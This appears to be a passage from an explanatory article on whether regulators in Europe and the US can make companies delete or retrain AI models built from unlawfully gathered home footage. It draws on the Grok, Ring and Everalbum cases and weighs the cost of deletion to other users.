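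European authorities have tended to target the training data. In 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over the training of its chatbot, Grok. The case ended that September when X agreed permanently not to train Grok on personal data it had collected from European users' public posts between 7 May and 1 August. On the same day the regulator requested what became EDPB Opinion 28/2024.

### Why one household can't get such an order

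The FTC brings these cases in its own name and decides what a settlement covers. Individuals cannot sue under the act it enforces. The FTC sent Ring's customers 117,044 refund payments, which Claims Journal (2024) puts at more than $5.6 million in total, or about $48 each. None of those customers could make Ring remove footage of their own living room from a model, and the order did not cover videos that Ring had labelled from March 2018 onwards.

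Every American order also followed an allegation of unlawful conduct, usually that a company had misled people or ignored children's privacy rules. Tau tells its customers plainly that it records them and trains on the video, so the complaint against Ring would not apply to Tau. A customer who changes their mind has no violation to report. That would change if Tau promised to stop using footage and then trained on it, though the customer would still depend on the FTC or the state to act.

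Wim has more options in Belgium, where he can complain to the data protection authority, challenge its decision in court or sue the company himself. But the authority chooses the remedy, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority doesn't have to use its corrective powers every time it finds a breach. If Wim sues, he still faces the question of whether the model contains his data. If the model is a movement policy, he would probably lose on that point even if he won on the illegal filming.

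### Is deletion worth the cost?

The case against deletion is strong when only one person objects. If a company trains a robot model on footage from 1,000 homes, destroying it because one dinner guest objects also takes it away from the other 999 households and from owners who paid $20,000 for a robot. A hurried replacement might be clumsier around children. If the model is a movement policy that reveals nothing about the guest, he would gain almost nothing from its deletion.

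The case against deleting a model is much weaker when the company gathered its whole collection unlawfully. Figure paid $15 million for its Index videos. A company that took as many without permission and then paid a $5.8 million settlement, as Ring did, would be about $9 million better off and would still have the model. Reuters notes that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations alleged against OkCupid. In a case like that, an order without deletion does little more than bar the company from misleading people again. The technology reporter Kate Kaye, quoted in Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms*, pointed out that algorithms are central to how many companies make money, so losing one hurts more than returning the data.

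Deletion deters companies only if it comes quickly. Everalbum had already replaced its models, and Clarifai had kept the photos for twelve years. An order should also cover later models built from the old weights, or the company keeps the benefit in its next version. A regulator could argue that Ring's order does this, because it covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the reviewed videos.

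Retraining avoids some of the harm to other users. A regulator could give the company a deadline, such as three months, to train a replacement on lawful footage, and let the old model keep running in people's homes until then. The company would pay for the new training run and lose any improvement that came from the unlawful footage. Owners would probably notice little more than a software update, but if most of the training data had been unlawful, the robot might be able to do fewer chores afterwards.
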